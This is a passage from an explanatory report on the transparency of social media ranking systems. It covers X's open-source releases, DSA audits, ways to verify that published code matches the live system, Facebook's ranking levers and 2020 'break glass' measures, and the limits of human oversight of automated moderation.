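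| Release | What it added | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023, old repository | Twitter's first published ranking code | Trained models, many inputs and settings |
| September 2025, old repository | A rebuilt feed pipeline and Grok labels | Models, prompts, score weights and settings in use |
| January 2026, new repository | The transformer-based system | Score weights and a trained model |
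| May 2026, new repository | A small trained model, classifiers and advertising code | Score weights, prompts and a shared code module |
| August 2026, new repository | Score weights and visibility rules | The Grok systems that predict rule violations |

When Twitter first published its code, Musk promised that outsiders could determine "with reasonable accuracy" what the system would probably show users. But people found only a few numbers, and even those were easy to misread. According to an analysis by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a reply was worth 27 retweets and a retweet was worth two likes, so a reply was worth 54 likes. Bekavac and Mayer cite the same analysis but give the value of a reply as 27 likes.

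The new repository was far smaller, at just under 10,000 lines according to Paul's *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*. Part of the reduction came from the simpler design, but researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) said the January code still didn't give them the transparency they needed to understand X.

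In May, X added a model that people can run on their own computers. *Phoenix*, X's documentation for the model, describes it as a miniature version of the production model, trained on the same engagement data. The demonstration takes the history of an imaginary user who liked three sports posts, retrieves 200 posts from a collection of 537,000 on sports, and ranks them. Researchers can change the history and see how the ranking changes. But the miniature is a frozen copy, while X trains the larger production model continuously, so results from the miniature may not hold for the production model. X's documents are also inconsistent about the miniature's size. The main notes list two layers and 256 numbers per post, while *Phoenix* lists four layers and 128 numbers.

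The code around the model was also incomplete. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, Aras found 18 references to a shared module that X hadn't published, so the part that assembles the feed couldn't be built as released. The classifiers came without their prompts. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, a blogger's walk-through of the May code, reports that the score weights were missing too.

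Antipov describes the score weights that X published in August as the ones in use. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said that anyone could now see the ranking code that the platform runs every day. If this is true, X has closed one of the most important gaps in the 2025 release, at least for its newer system, but outsiders still have only the company's statements as evidence.

Updates came much less often than Musk had promised. On 10 January, in a post quoted by PPC Land (2026), he said X would publish the code within seven days and repeat this every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. About four months later, BeInCrypto's *X Algorithm Repo Sits at One Commit 4 Months After Open-Source Promise* reported that X hadn't changed the repository since its launch. X updated the code in May, about 16 weeks after the January release, and again in August, 13 weeks after that.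 On Musk's schedule, X would have published seven updates by August.

In July, Musk made a larger promise, that X would release its entire code "with no exceptions" after a security review and invite third parties to check that it matched the code on X's servers, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). Despite that promise, X kept the Grok systems private in the August release. X let outside researchers try the code before the release, and they trained and ran the ranking model, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This is good evidence that the published code works, but it doesn't show that X uses the same code to build people's feeds. There is no public record of anyone comparing the published code with the code on X's servers.

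### What the DSA's auditors check

X chose what to publish and when, but Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the platform meets its obligations under the law, give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and recommend improvements where needed. The platform must then send their report to the European Commission. A platform that gets anything less than "positive" has a month to set out what it will do, or explain why it won't follow a recommendation.

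In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. They looked at how auditors had checked the rules on explaining and controlling recommendations, on advertising to minors and on advertising based on sensitive data. The auditors worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial accounts. It offers them five ways to gather evidence. To check that a platform provides a feed without profiling, for example, an auditor could:

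- inspect design documents, settings or samples of code
- observe an employee switching the feed on
- question managers about how it works
- ask a third party to confirm what the managers said
- repeat the procedure independently.

Auditors can learn a lot this way that outsiders can't. Bekavac and Mayer couldn't question engineers or look up the 30 weights, while an auditor can ask to do both. But these methods mainly establish that a control exists and works at the time of the check. Switching to the unprofiled feed once shows an auditor that the switch works. To find out whether the feed ignores a user's past, the auditor needs repeated runs with accounts that behave differently, as in a sock-puppet audit.

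Solarova and colleagues found that auditors facing the same obligation on different platforms differed in their methods and technical depth and reached inconsistent outcomes. They found no methods capable of assessing complex algorithmic behaviour. Part of the problem is that the rules let one auditor accept a document that another would reject. They require relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence but set no threshold for it, and they do not define the "plain and intelligible language" in which platforms must explain their ranking.

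Yearly audits also suit a company's accounts better than its feed, because an approval procedure in an accounts department usually stays the same from month to month. If X changed its algorithm every 48 hours, the slower end of the range Musk gave in 2023, it would make more than 180 changes between yearly audits.

Critics also worry about the auditors' independence, because the platforms pay them. Some auditors have relied heavily on what the platforms reported about themselves. An auditor who used TikTok's explanations to check its recommendations could have wrongly concluded that accounts had commented on videos. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms or funding auditors publicly as possible remedies, and want auditors to test systems with simulated users. They also warn that stricter standards could force every platform through the same tests, even when its system works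 differently or has changed.

### What regulators and researchers can ask for

Regulators can ask more specific questions. Under Article 40(3), the Commission or the national regulator responsible for a platform can require it to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its ranking. A regulator could therefore ask what an A/B test found before a launch. To judge whether the answer makes sense, the Commission can draw on technical specialists at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in Seville in 2023 as part of the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

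Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers get non-public data that they need to study risks to society. They apply to the national regulator in the country where the platform is established. They must be independent of commercial interests, able to protect the data and willing to publish their results free of charge. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide what the researchers need.

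The Commission's detailed rules for this process took effect at the end of October 2025. The DSA doesn't list source code as something researchers can request, although Bekavac and Mayer point out that nothing in Article 40(4) excludes it. Platforms have also resisted easier forms of access. One of the Commission's three grounds for fining X in December 2025 was its failure to give researchers access to data that was already public.

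For many questions, researchers may do better to request results than code. Someone studying the checkmark could ask for the scores of 10,000 posts, each with and without the checkmark. Those scores would show more about its effect than the 615,000 lines of code do, and X would find it harder to claim that they expose a trade secret. Bekavac and Mayer suggest using their list of dead-ends to make such precise requests. A researcher who didn't know that the model receives the checkmark might never think to ask about its effect.

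### Proving that published code is the code that runs

To reproduce a single user's feed, an outsider would need the trained model, the score weights and the value of every setting that applied to that user. Grok's prompts would show what Grok had been asked to look for, but its answers can vary, so the outsider would also need the labels that X stored. Bekavac and Mayer add that X should mark which parts of the code are in use and publish a new version whenever the live system changes.

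All this could still describe a system that X doesn't run. One way to check would be to take a random sample of feeds that people actually received, give the disclosed system the same inputs and compare the results. Suppose a platform used different code for a share *f* of its feeds. The chance that a sample of *n* feeds includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a platform used code other than the published version for 1% of feeds, a random sample of 300 feeds would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it did so for 0.1% of feeds, the auditor would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. The auditor has to choose the feeds, since a platform could supply only those that match the published code. Recordings donated by users would show independently what appeared on their screens, although volunteers aren't a random sample.

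The comparison works only if the disclosed system gives the same answer every time. X's 2025 code has an option to add random noise to the weights, but it generates the noise from the user and the date, so an auditor with the same inputs should be able to reproduce it. Continuous training is harder to deal with, because X would have to keep a copy of the model as it was when it ranked each sampled feed, along with the posts it considered and the user history it used. Keeping these records for everyone would be expensive and bad for privacy. But if a regulator announced which minutes of the previous day it wanted to check, X would need to keep complete records for only a day or two.

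## How can operators change a ranking system while it runs?

Only the operator can correct a fault in a ranking system, though outsiders may find it. The operator's engineers rarely have to stop the feed to make a correction, because the software reads many of its settings while it runs. Some changes affect the next feed a user opens, while others need weeks of preparation. Changes range in strength from adjusting a single score weight to retraining the ranking model with a limit on harm.

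### Changing score weights

A new score weight takes effect as soon as the software loads it, because the ranking model's predictions stay the same and only their weighted sum changes. Posts A and B scored 0.229 and 0.600 under Twitter's 2023 weights. If engineers halved the weight on a reply, A would score 0.202 and B 0.465, so B would still rank first. To put A first, they would have to cut both reply weights by about 84%, which would also push down every other post that people reply to, including requests for advice and news from friends.

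The best-known example is Facebook's change of January 2018, when it rebuilt its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reconstructed the change from internal documents. Facebook gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or message. According to an internal note described by KVIA, an American television station, the company based these values on experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments. Its analysts then estimated how many more posts people would write after getting such feedback. The weights therefore reflected how well a reaction kept people posting rather than how much readers valued the post.

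As Facebook had expected, people spent less time on the platform. In tests in August 2018, the change also slowed a long decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. But authors adapted to the new weights. A Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to go from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Both had reasons to blame the algorithm (BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in half a year), but Facebook's own data scientists also warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Although engineers can restore an old weight quickly, authors may keep the habits they learned under the new one.

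### Demoting a class of posts

A demotion usually multiplies a post's score by a number below one. To demote a whole class of posts, the operator first needs a classifier that recognises them. When Facebook (2017) decided to demote "engagement bait", such as posts that asked Aries readers to like them, its staff categorised hundreds of thousands of posts to train a model. Facebook began demoting individual posts the week it announced the change, and phased in stricter demotions of repeat offenders' Pages over several weeks to give publishers time to adapt.

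Suppose an operator halves post B's score from 0.600 to 0.300. Post A has only 0.229, so B still ranks first and the viewer sees no difference. The operator would have to cut B's score by more than 62% to put A ahead. If 20 other candidates had scores between 0.300 and 0.600, the same halving would move B down 20 places. The effect of a demotion therefore depends on the scores of the other candidates for each person's feed, so engineers can't work it out from the multiplier alone.

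Facebook's demotions could be too weak to offset extremely high scores. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post article based on leaked documents, reports that the average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and a few posts could reach a billion. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a newsletter summary, demotions reduced a post's score by 50% to 90%, so even the harshest would have left a billion-point post with 100 million points. Engineers would have had to halve its score about 22 times to make it ordinary. The multiplier was working as written, unlike in Facebook's later demotion bug.

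If an operator demotes a post by halving its score, a post with a very high score can still rank near the top. The operator can prevent this by capping scores or by barring demoted posts from the top positions. It also has to treat negative scores separately, since halving −0.2 gives −0.1 and moves the post up.

Facebook also tried proportional demotion, which cuts a post's score by the classifier's confidence that the post breaks a rule. At 5% confidence, post B would keep 95% of its score, or 0.570, and it would fall behind A only above 62% confidence. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, explains that Facebook's classifiers were too inaccurate to catch most rule-breaking posts at high confidence, so the company had to act on low-confidence guesses to reach most of them. Its executives accepted this only gradually. Acting on these guesses also puts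 a small penalty on many harmless posts.

YouTube's reduction of borderline videos in 2019 is the best-known case of demoting a class of content. Outside evaluators rated videos under public guidelines. Each video received up to nine opinions, and certified experts, such as doctors, rated videos on some subjects. YouTube trained models on these ratings and ran the models on hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reports more than 30 changes between January and the autumn. It also reports that the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70% on average. This figure is YouTube's own and compares two periods, so other changes in what people watched may have contributed to the drop. It excludes views through subscriptions and searches.

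Demoting an entire subject affects good sources as well as bad ones. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) covers 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations, from the years in which Meta reduced news and political content. Reactions to news fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the publishers posted no less than before. Low-quality outlets lost the most, but reactions to high-quality outlets fell too. Reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of shops and sports leagues, rose over the same period, so a general loss of interest in Facebook is unlikely to explain the fall. Reactions are only a stand-in for views, however.

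### Adding filters

A filter removes a candidate whatever its score, whereas a demoted candidate can still appear if its score is high enough. The filter takes effect on the next feed or list of recommendations, but an author whose item is removed by mistake loses the whole audience there.

In October 2020, Facebook removed all groups less than 21 days old from its recommendations. Its classifiers couldn't detect harmful groups in their first two weeks, when some of them grew fastest. The rule required no judgement about any group's purpose, so it also hid new neighbourhood and hobby groups. Another filter removed "civic" groups, those that discuss news and politics. This filter required a judgement about each group's subject, which could change. As Jackson notes, many neighbourhood groups became civic during the protests after the murder of George Floyd.

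Filtering recommendations also can't stop groups from spreading in other ways. The "Stop the Steal" groups, which claimed that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, spread largely through invitations, and 0.3% of their members sent 30% of those.

### Slowing the spread

Operators can also make posts harder to share. Suppose again that each share of a post leads on average to 0.8 more, for a total of 5 shares. Reducing 0.8 by a tenth, to 0.72, lowers the total to about 3.6, or 29% fewer. A small limit on sharing applies at once and its effect grows with each step in the chain of shares, whereas halving post B's score may change nothing.

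Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal post, proposed testing limits on the spread of reshared posts in countries at risk of violence. One limit would slow posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares, and another would demote posts at least two reshares from the original. The test would run for a month in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with 3% of users under the various limits and 1% as a control group. Because these limits don't depend on a post's content, they work where the operator has few fact-checkers and poor classifiers. An employee commented that demoting long reshare chains had already reduced inflammatory posts in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, but gave no figures.

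Limits on long reshare chains should affect misinformation more than other posts. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) traced about a billion posts that American adults shared around the 2020 election. False posts spread mainly through long chains of individual users, while other posts relied on Pages with large followings. A limit on chains would also delay an accurate flood warning that neighbours pass to each other.

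These interventions slow the platform's growth. When Facebook limited how many group invitations a person could send in a day, confirmed invitations fell by 16–29% and the number of groups active each day fell by 1–2%. The limit stopped some of the most active recruiters, including 400 members of the first Stop the Steal group on a single day, but Facebook decided to use it only in emergencies. Instagram took a cruder approach. According to The Markup (2020), it hid the "recent" tab on hashtag pages from American users just before the election to slow the spread of misinformation, and restored it in early December.

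### Dropping an engagement signal

An operator can also stop counting an engagement signal. Without the points for replies that the author engages with, post A scores 0.154 and post B scores 0.300, so B still ranks first. Without any reply points, they score 0.100 and 0.030, and A ranks first. The scores change at once, but other signals often carry much of the same information. People who argue under a post also spend time on it, so a weight on viewing time would restore some of B's advantage. If the ranking model still uses past replies as an input, only retraining can remove them from its predictions.

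Facebook used this method to reverse part of its 2018 change. It had been raising a post's score based on a model's estimate of how many people would comment on the post or share it further down the chain. Early tests showed that giving this estimate less weight for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Hagey and Horwitz date the change for these subjects to spring 2020. Rosen (2021) writes in Facebook's own account, *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, that the company began phasing out such models for political and social content in late 2019. The change depended on recognising civic posts, which Facebook's classifier often failed to do in the countries at highest risk.

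Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed extending the change to all subjects. After meeting with Zuckerberg in April 2020, she wrote that he was open to testing it but that Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions. In August 2021, the company said it would expand tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight for political posts. It also reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank.

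### Retraining with a limit on harm

The strongest change alters what the ranking model learns to achieve. Instead of correcting an engagement score afterwards, the operator can train the system to solve this problem:

maximise expected engagement, subject to expected harm ≤ c

Here *c* is the most harm the operator will accept, such as a maximum number of harmful views per million. A standard method for solving such problems replaces the limit with a penalty:

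score = expected engagement − λ × expected harm

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the price of harm, in engagement points. To see how the limit determines the price, take three places in people's feeds. In each, the system can show either a risky post or a harmless one that would earn fewer points. One of the choices is between posts B and A, and all the harm figures are invented:

| Risky post | Points lost by replacing it | Expected harm avoided | Points lost per unit of harm |
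|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.371 | 0.020 | 18.6 |
| C | 0.050 | 0.010 | 5.0 |
| D | 0.200 | 0.005 | 40.0 |

The risky posts have a combined expected harm of 0.035. If the limit *c* is 0.025, replacing C meets it with the least loss in ranking score. Any λ between 5 and 18.6 does this, because C then scores below its replacement while B and D stay in place. If the operator lowers *c* to 0.010, B must be replaced as well, which requires a λ between 18.6 and 40. At λ = 20, for example, B scores 0.600 − 20 × 0.020 = 0.200, which is below A's 0.229. If harm is already below the limit, λ is zero and the limit doesn't change the ranking.

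A live system has far too many posts for such a table, so software can raise λ, the penalty on harm, whenever measured harm exceeds *c* and lower it when harm falls below *c*. X's staff directly set a similar penalty, a weight of −234 on a predicted report, whereas under the constrained form people choose how much harm to accept and the software works out the penalty.

Training can take hours, and testing the result takes days or weeks. The method also needs a good measure of harm. If a classifier misses a kind of abuse, the system applies no penalty to it and will rank it higher whenever it attracts engagement. The system can also meet a limit on average harm while a few users receive most of that harm.

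Zuckerberg's condition of April 2020, by contrast, let Facebook reduce harm only if engagement didn't fall materially. Reducing harm may sometimes have little effect on engagement. Northwestern University (2026) reports a study of feeds on Bluesky, a smaller social network, over the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. A simple redesign of the ranking reduced toxic political content without hurting users' overall experience. But a good experience doesn't guarantee the engagement from which a platform earns its money.

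### Facebook's "break glass" measures in 2020

Before the 2020 US election, Facebook prepared 63 emergency changes, which it called "break glass" measures. Many details come from a leaked draft memo by staff of the January 6th Select Committee (2023), which investigated the attack on the US Capitol. Samidh Chakrabarti's civic integrity team developed the measures under Guy Rosen, the vice-president for integrity. The team met internal resistance but eventually persuaded Zuckerberg and other executives. Several days after the election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's internal ratings of news quality, according to three people with knowledge of the decision.

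The memo lists dates for some of the measures:

| Measure | Introduced | Lifted | Restored | Lifted again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude new groups from recommendations | 4 October | Never | – | – |
| Slow links from unfamiliar websites that may contain misinformation | 9 October | 10 December | Not listed | – |
| Demote posts with keywords about voter fraud | 5 November | 30 November | 6 January, for a new claim | 30 January |
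| Demote people who repeatedly shared false posts | 5 November | 3 December | 14 January | 29 January |
| Demote low-quality news and boost high-quality news | 7 November | 10 December | 13 January | 16 February |

Facebook aimed to lift the measures on 8 December 2020, when its metrics for violent incitement had returned to their earlier level. It had refused a senator's request to keep them until the elections in Georgia on 5 January, because it reserved them for national events. Staff switched off three of the measures early by mistake, including a freeze on comments in groups with a lot of hateful or violent speech. The company left those three off, reasoning that the error was "not likely to be obvious". After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, employees began restoring many of the measures.

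Rosen denied that lifting them had contributed to the attack. He wrote that Facebook had turned some off gradually as warning signs subsided and had left many in place until the inauguration. He held the attackers and those who incited them responsible.

Two studies suggest that the measures reduced misinformation, though neither can prove it. González-Bailón and colleagues found that daily views of widely shared false posts fell from about 50 million in July to almost none just before the election. Views spiked the day after the election, declined, and rose again in December as Facebook lifted the measures. But the pre-election decline had started months before the first measures in the table. The researchers, who included Meta employees, call their evidence descriptive. Meta refused or ignored the academic researchers' requests for more details about what it had changed.

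Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024) found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until March. Facebook's main news-quality measure was off for about eight weeks of that time, so it can't fully explain the drop. The measures also overlapped with a published experiment that compared Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed. The researchers who ran it used Facebook's ranking as their baseline but didn't report that Facebook had changed it during the experiment.

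### Who may use these controls?

At Facebook, the staff who understood the controls needed other people's permission to use them. The public policy team, according to the memo, had final approval over the civic integrity team's work. According to documents obtained by BuzzFeed News, a former data scientist accused the policy team of weakening attempts to improve the feed and of removing misinformation penalties from right-wing pages. Former committee investigators wrote in Just Security that proposals like the break-glass measures met resistance more often for political than for openly financial reasons. But after the attack, Facebook's growth team "urgently" asked for an end to the limits on groups.

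In February 2023, Elon Musk reportedly had Twitter's ranking system overridden to promote his own posts. His post about the Super Bowl had received 9.1 million views, while President Biden's had received nearly 29 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, based on interviews and internal documents, reports that Musk brought in about 80 people to fix this and that his deputies threatened engineers with dismissal. Within a day, the code multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 and exempted them from the filters and from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. By comparison, Twitter's multiplier for paying subscribers was at most four.

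Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee (Fortune, 2023). But he had joked about his posts filling people's feeds and promised adjustments to the "algorithm". *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023) describes data collected at Queensland University of Technology that seem to confirm the unusual reach. Such data can't show which line of code caused the reach, and Platformer's insiders remain the only source for the factor of 1,000. They said Twitter later lowered the factor but kept a boost.

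An operator could make such an override harder by requiring approval from two departments, logging every emergency change and giving each one an expiry date. These rules would also have helped Facebook notice the three measures it switched off by mistake. They can't bind an owner who can dismiss everyone involved, unless someone outside the company can inspect the log.

In January 2025, after Trump's election, Meta stopped demoting civic content, which was a lasting policy change rather than an emergency measure. Talaga and colleagues found that reactions to news rose again, especially for low-quality outlets. There seems to be no public record of emergency ranking changes during a war, election or disaster in 2025 or 2026 that compares with the one for 2020. The 2020 record is itself incomplete, as Jackson, who helped write the leaked memo, counts descriptions of only 12 of the 63 measures.

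## How well can people supervise automated moderation decisions?

A few executives could decide on Facebook's emergency measures one by one because each measure changed millions of feeds at once. Moderation requires separate decisions about individual posts and accounts, far too many for people to make them all. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024. People supervise the moderation software by setting its limits, reviewing some of its decisions and hearing appeals.

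### From score to appeal

The simplest moderation software compares a digital fingerprint of each image or video with those of known material. *Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021) explains that some fingerprints still match after small alterations, but that the method can't recognise new material.

Operators use classifiers to give each new post a score, such as the estimated probability that it breaks a particular rule. The operator sets two thresholds. Software removes posts that score above the upper threshold and sends those that score between the two to a human reviewer. Posts below the lower threshold stay up unless a user reports them. Operators may demote doubtful posts instead of removing them.

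Platforms usually order the review queue by priority rather than by time of arrival. One simple rule multiplies the probability that a post violates policy by its expected views, so a post with a 30% probability and 100,000 expected views ranks far ahead of one with 80% and 500. Operators can also weight posts by severity, so that a threat ranks above an insult. Meta also uses large language models to take clearly harmless posts out of the queue, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

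If the reviewer removes the post, its author can appeal, and another reviewer or model reviews the post. The operator then uses the reviewers' decisions as labels to train the next version of the classifier.

### When violations are rare

Suppose people publish one billion posts, of which 0.1%, or one million, break the rules. A classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

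correct flags = 1,000,000 × 0.90 = 900,000

wrong flags = 999,000,000 × 0.005 = 4,995,000

share of flags that are right = 900,000 / 5,895,000 = 15%

The classifier catches 90% of rule-breaking posts (its recall) and misjudges only one harmless post in 200. But because of the base-rate problem, only 15% of its flags are right (its precision), since there are 999 harmless posts for every one that breaks the rules.

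The same classifier classifies 99.5% of all posts correctly. A program that never flagged anything would get 99.9% right, because that is the share of posts that are harmless. Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, used a similar example to argue that "99.9% accuracy" is practically meaningless.

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) let a model report toxic comments on a Reddit forum. So many of its reports were wrong that the moderators asked the researchers to shut it down.

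Wrong flags also affect some people far more than others. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. The services often treated words such as "black" as signs of hate speech. They wrongly flagged posts that answered hate speech or reclaimed slurs, yet missed hateful posts that avoided obvious words. Someone who writes about racism may therefore lose many posts to a classifier that rarely affects other users.

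### Moving the threshold

An operator can make the classifier more or less cautious by moving the threshold. The table uses invented but consistent figures for one classifier and the same billion posts:

| Threshold | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Rule-breaking posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 970,000 | 30 million | 3% | 30,000 |
| Low (the example above) | 900,000 | 5 million | 15% | 100,000 |
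| High | 700,000 | 500,000 | 58% | 300,000 |
| Very high | 400,000 | 20,000 | 95% | 600,000 |

Suppose the operator automatically removes posts above the very high threshold and sends those between low and very high to reviewers. The queue then holds about 5.5 million posts, of which 500,000 break the rules. Reviewing the whole queue at 30 seconds per post would take 45,600 hours. If the billion posts appeared in one day, the operator would need about 7,600 people reviewing for six hours each. A billion posts a day is a modest assumption for a large operator, since Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the content produced on Facebook and Instagram at hundreds of billions of pieces per quarter.

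The operator could start human review at the high threshold instead. That would cut the queue to about 780,000 posts and the staff to about 1,100, but another 200,000 rule-breaking posts would never reach a reviewer. Only a better classifier can reduce wrongful removals, missed harm and workload at the same time.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the score is a reliable probability, the operator does least damage by removing posts above this value:

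threshold = cost of a wrongful removal / (cost of a wrongful removal + cost of a missed violation)

If missing a terrorist video is 19 times as bad as removing a harmless one, a video should be removed when the probability that it is terrorist content exceeds 1/20, or 5%. If wrongly removing a joke is four times as bad as missing an insult, the threshold for removing a post as an insult is 4/5, or 80%. No classifier can determine how bad each error is, so people have to decide this for every rule. Hartmann and colleagues recommended that the companies selling moderation services give their customers better guidance on setting thresholds.

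### Why human review weakens

Rare violations are a problem for human reviewers too. Suppose they correctly judge 90% of the posts in the queue of 5.5 million. They remove 450,000 of the 500,000 rule-breaking posts, but also 10% of the harmless ones, or about 498,000, so more than half of their removals are mistakes. These reviewers wrongly remove about 25 times as many posts as the software does above its very high threshold, because the software handles the clear cases and leaves them the hard ones.

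If a second reviewer had to confirm every removal, and the two made mistakes independently, wrongful removals would fall sharply, to about 50,000. Correct removals would also fall, to 405,000, and reviewers would do 17% more work. But reviewers who follow the same guidelines and see the same flag tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

A reviewer can recognise nudity in thirty seconds, but can't watch a ten-minute video or find out what a slang word means in another country in that time. Some outsourced reviewers earn as little as $1.80 an hour and suffer severe mental health problems from what they have to watch, according to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite. Few people stay in these jobs long enough to become experts.

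Knowing that the software has flagged a post can affect a reviewer's judgment. If most flags have been right, agreeing with the next one is quick and easy to defend. Reviewers who find that nine out of ten flagged posts are harmless may get into the habit of dismissing flags, including one for a real threat. People also don't reliably notice when the software deserves less trust. Lai and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied more on a model when it was handling unfamiliar data, even though it performed worse on that data.

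Classifiers then learn some of the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers often mistake a dialect for abuse, the next classifier learns from their labels to flag the dialect, sends them more of it and gets more wrong labels. Hartmann and colleagues point to studies that found stereotyping among human moderators and warn that it can pass into training data and models. Reviewers may never label the rule-breaking posts that the classifier misses, unless users report them or the operator has people label a random sample.

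### Can human oversight add failures of its own?

In *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025) argue that flaws in human oversight can increase the risk of a cascade, a large failure that builds up from several apparently trivial ones. For example, people who check a recommender's data may make small errors, from which the system learns poor associations. Its recommendations seem fine at first but gradually get worse. Nobody connects the decline with the original errors, and users' reactions to the poor recommendations can speed it up.

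Kennedy and colleagues rely mainly on European Commission research on people overseeing algorithmic decisions. These overseers gave "correct" oversight only about half the time, mainly because they put their organisation's goals ahead of principles of responsible AI. Kennedy and colleagues also warn that human overseers can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a system they barely control.

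"Cascade!" is a three-page position paper with no new data. The research it cites concerned discrimination rather than content moderation, and a 50% success rate doesn't show whether the decisions would have been better with no overseers. One of its examples supports more human oversight. A review of Meta's conduct in Israel and Palestine found that Meta's software flagged potentially violating Arabic posts at a much higher rate than Hebrew ones, probably because the company had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Kennedy and colleagues blame this kind of imbalance on too few resources for human oversight.

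Lai and colleagues found that people can improve a classifier's decisions by choosing where it is used. In a randomised experiment, 240 paid online workers tried out a toxicity model and chose keywords for which they trusted its decisions. The model could then flag only comments containing those words. This raised its precision, even though the workers weren't professional moderators. When the model had been trained on comments from the same community, this approach also beat keyword rules that people wrote without a model. When it had been trained on other data, the workers still improved its results, but keyword rules alone did better. The experiment didn't compare this approach with reviewing posts one at a time.

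### YouTube in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube sent reviewers home because of the pandemic and let software remove more videos without human review. It reported about 11.4 million removals from April to June, up from 6.1 million in the previous three months. Creators appealed about 325,000 of these removals, roughly twice as many as before. YouTube restored about half of these videos, up from a quarter.

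YouTube had expected more mistakes. On subjects such as child safety and violent extremism, it chose to remove too much rather than too little. People were also uploading and watching different videos during lockdown, so automation may not explain the whole increase. Shenkman and colleagues quote a *Politico* report that found far more takedowns across platforms that year, but much less success at detecting questionable content.

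### Meta's cut in automated enforcement

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would rely less on automated moderation. Zuckerberg said its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Meta kept automated detection for severe violations such as terrorism and fraud, but for other violations it waited for users to report a post. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation that welcomed the change, wrote that several reviewers would have to agree on any removal, but Meta wrote in its own report that this applies only in some cases.

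Before the change, Meta had estimated that one or two out of every ten removals might be mistakes. It raised its thresholds, turned off systems that were wrong too often, and reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by half by the end of March 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* pointed out that Meta did not explain how it had calculated this.

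Part of the improvement may reflect fewer removals. *Meta's Free-Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, reports that removals worldwide fell by a third, from nearly 2.4 billion to 1.6 billion in a quarter. If precision had stayed the same, mistakes would also have fallen by a third. The summary also reports that violent and graphic content rose to 0.09% of views on Facebook, and that bullying increased.

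Comparisons of removal numbers depend heavily on the baseline. Meta removed 366 million pieces of spam in early 2025, half as many as in the previous quarter but only 16% fewer than a year earlier. It also removed 1 billion fake accounts, down from 1.4 billion in the previous quarter but up from 631 million a year earlier.

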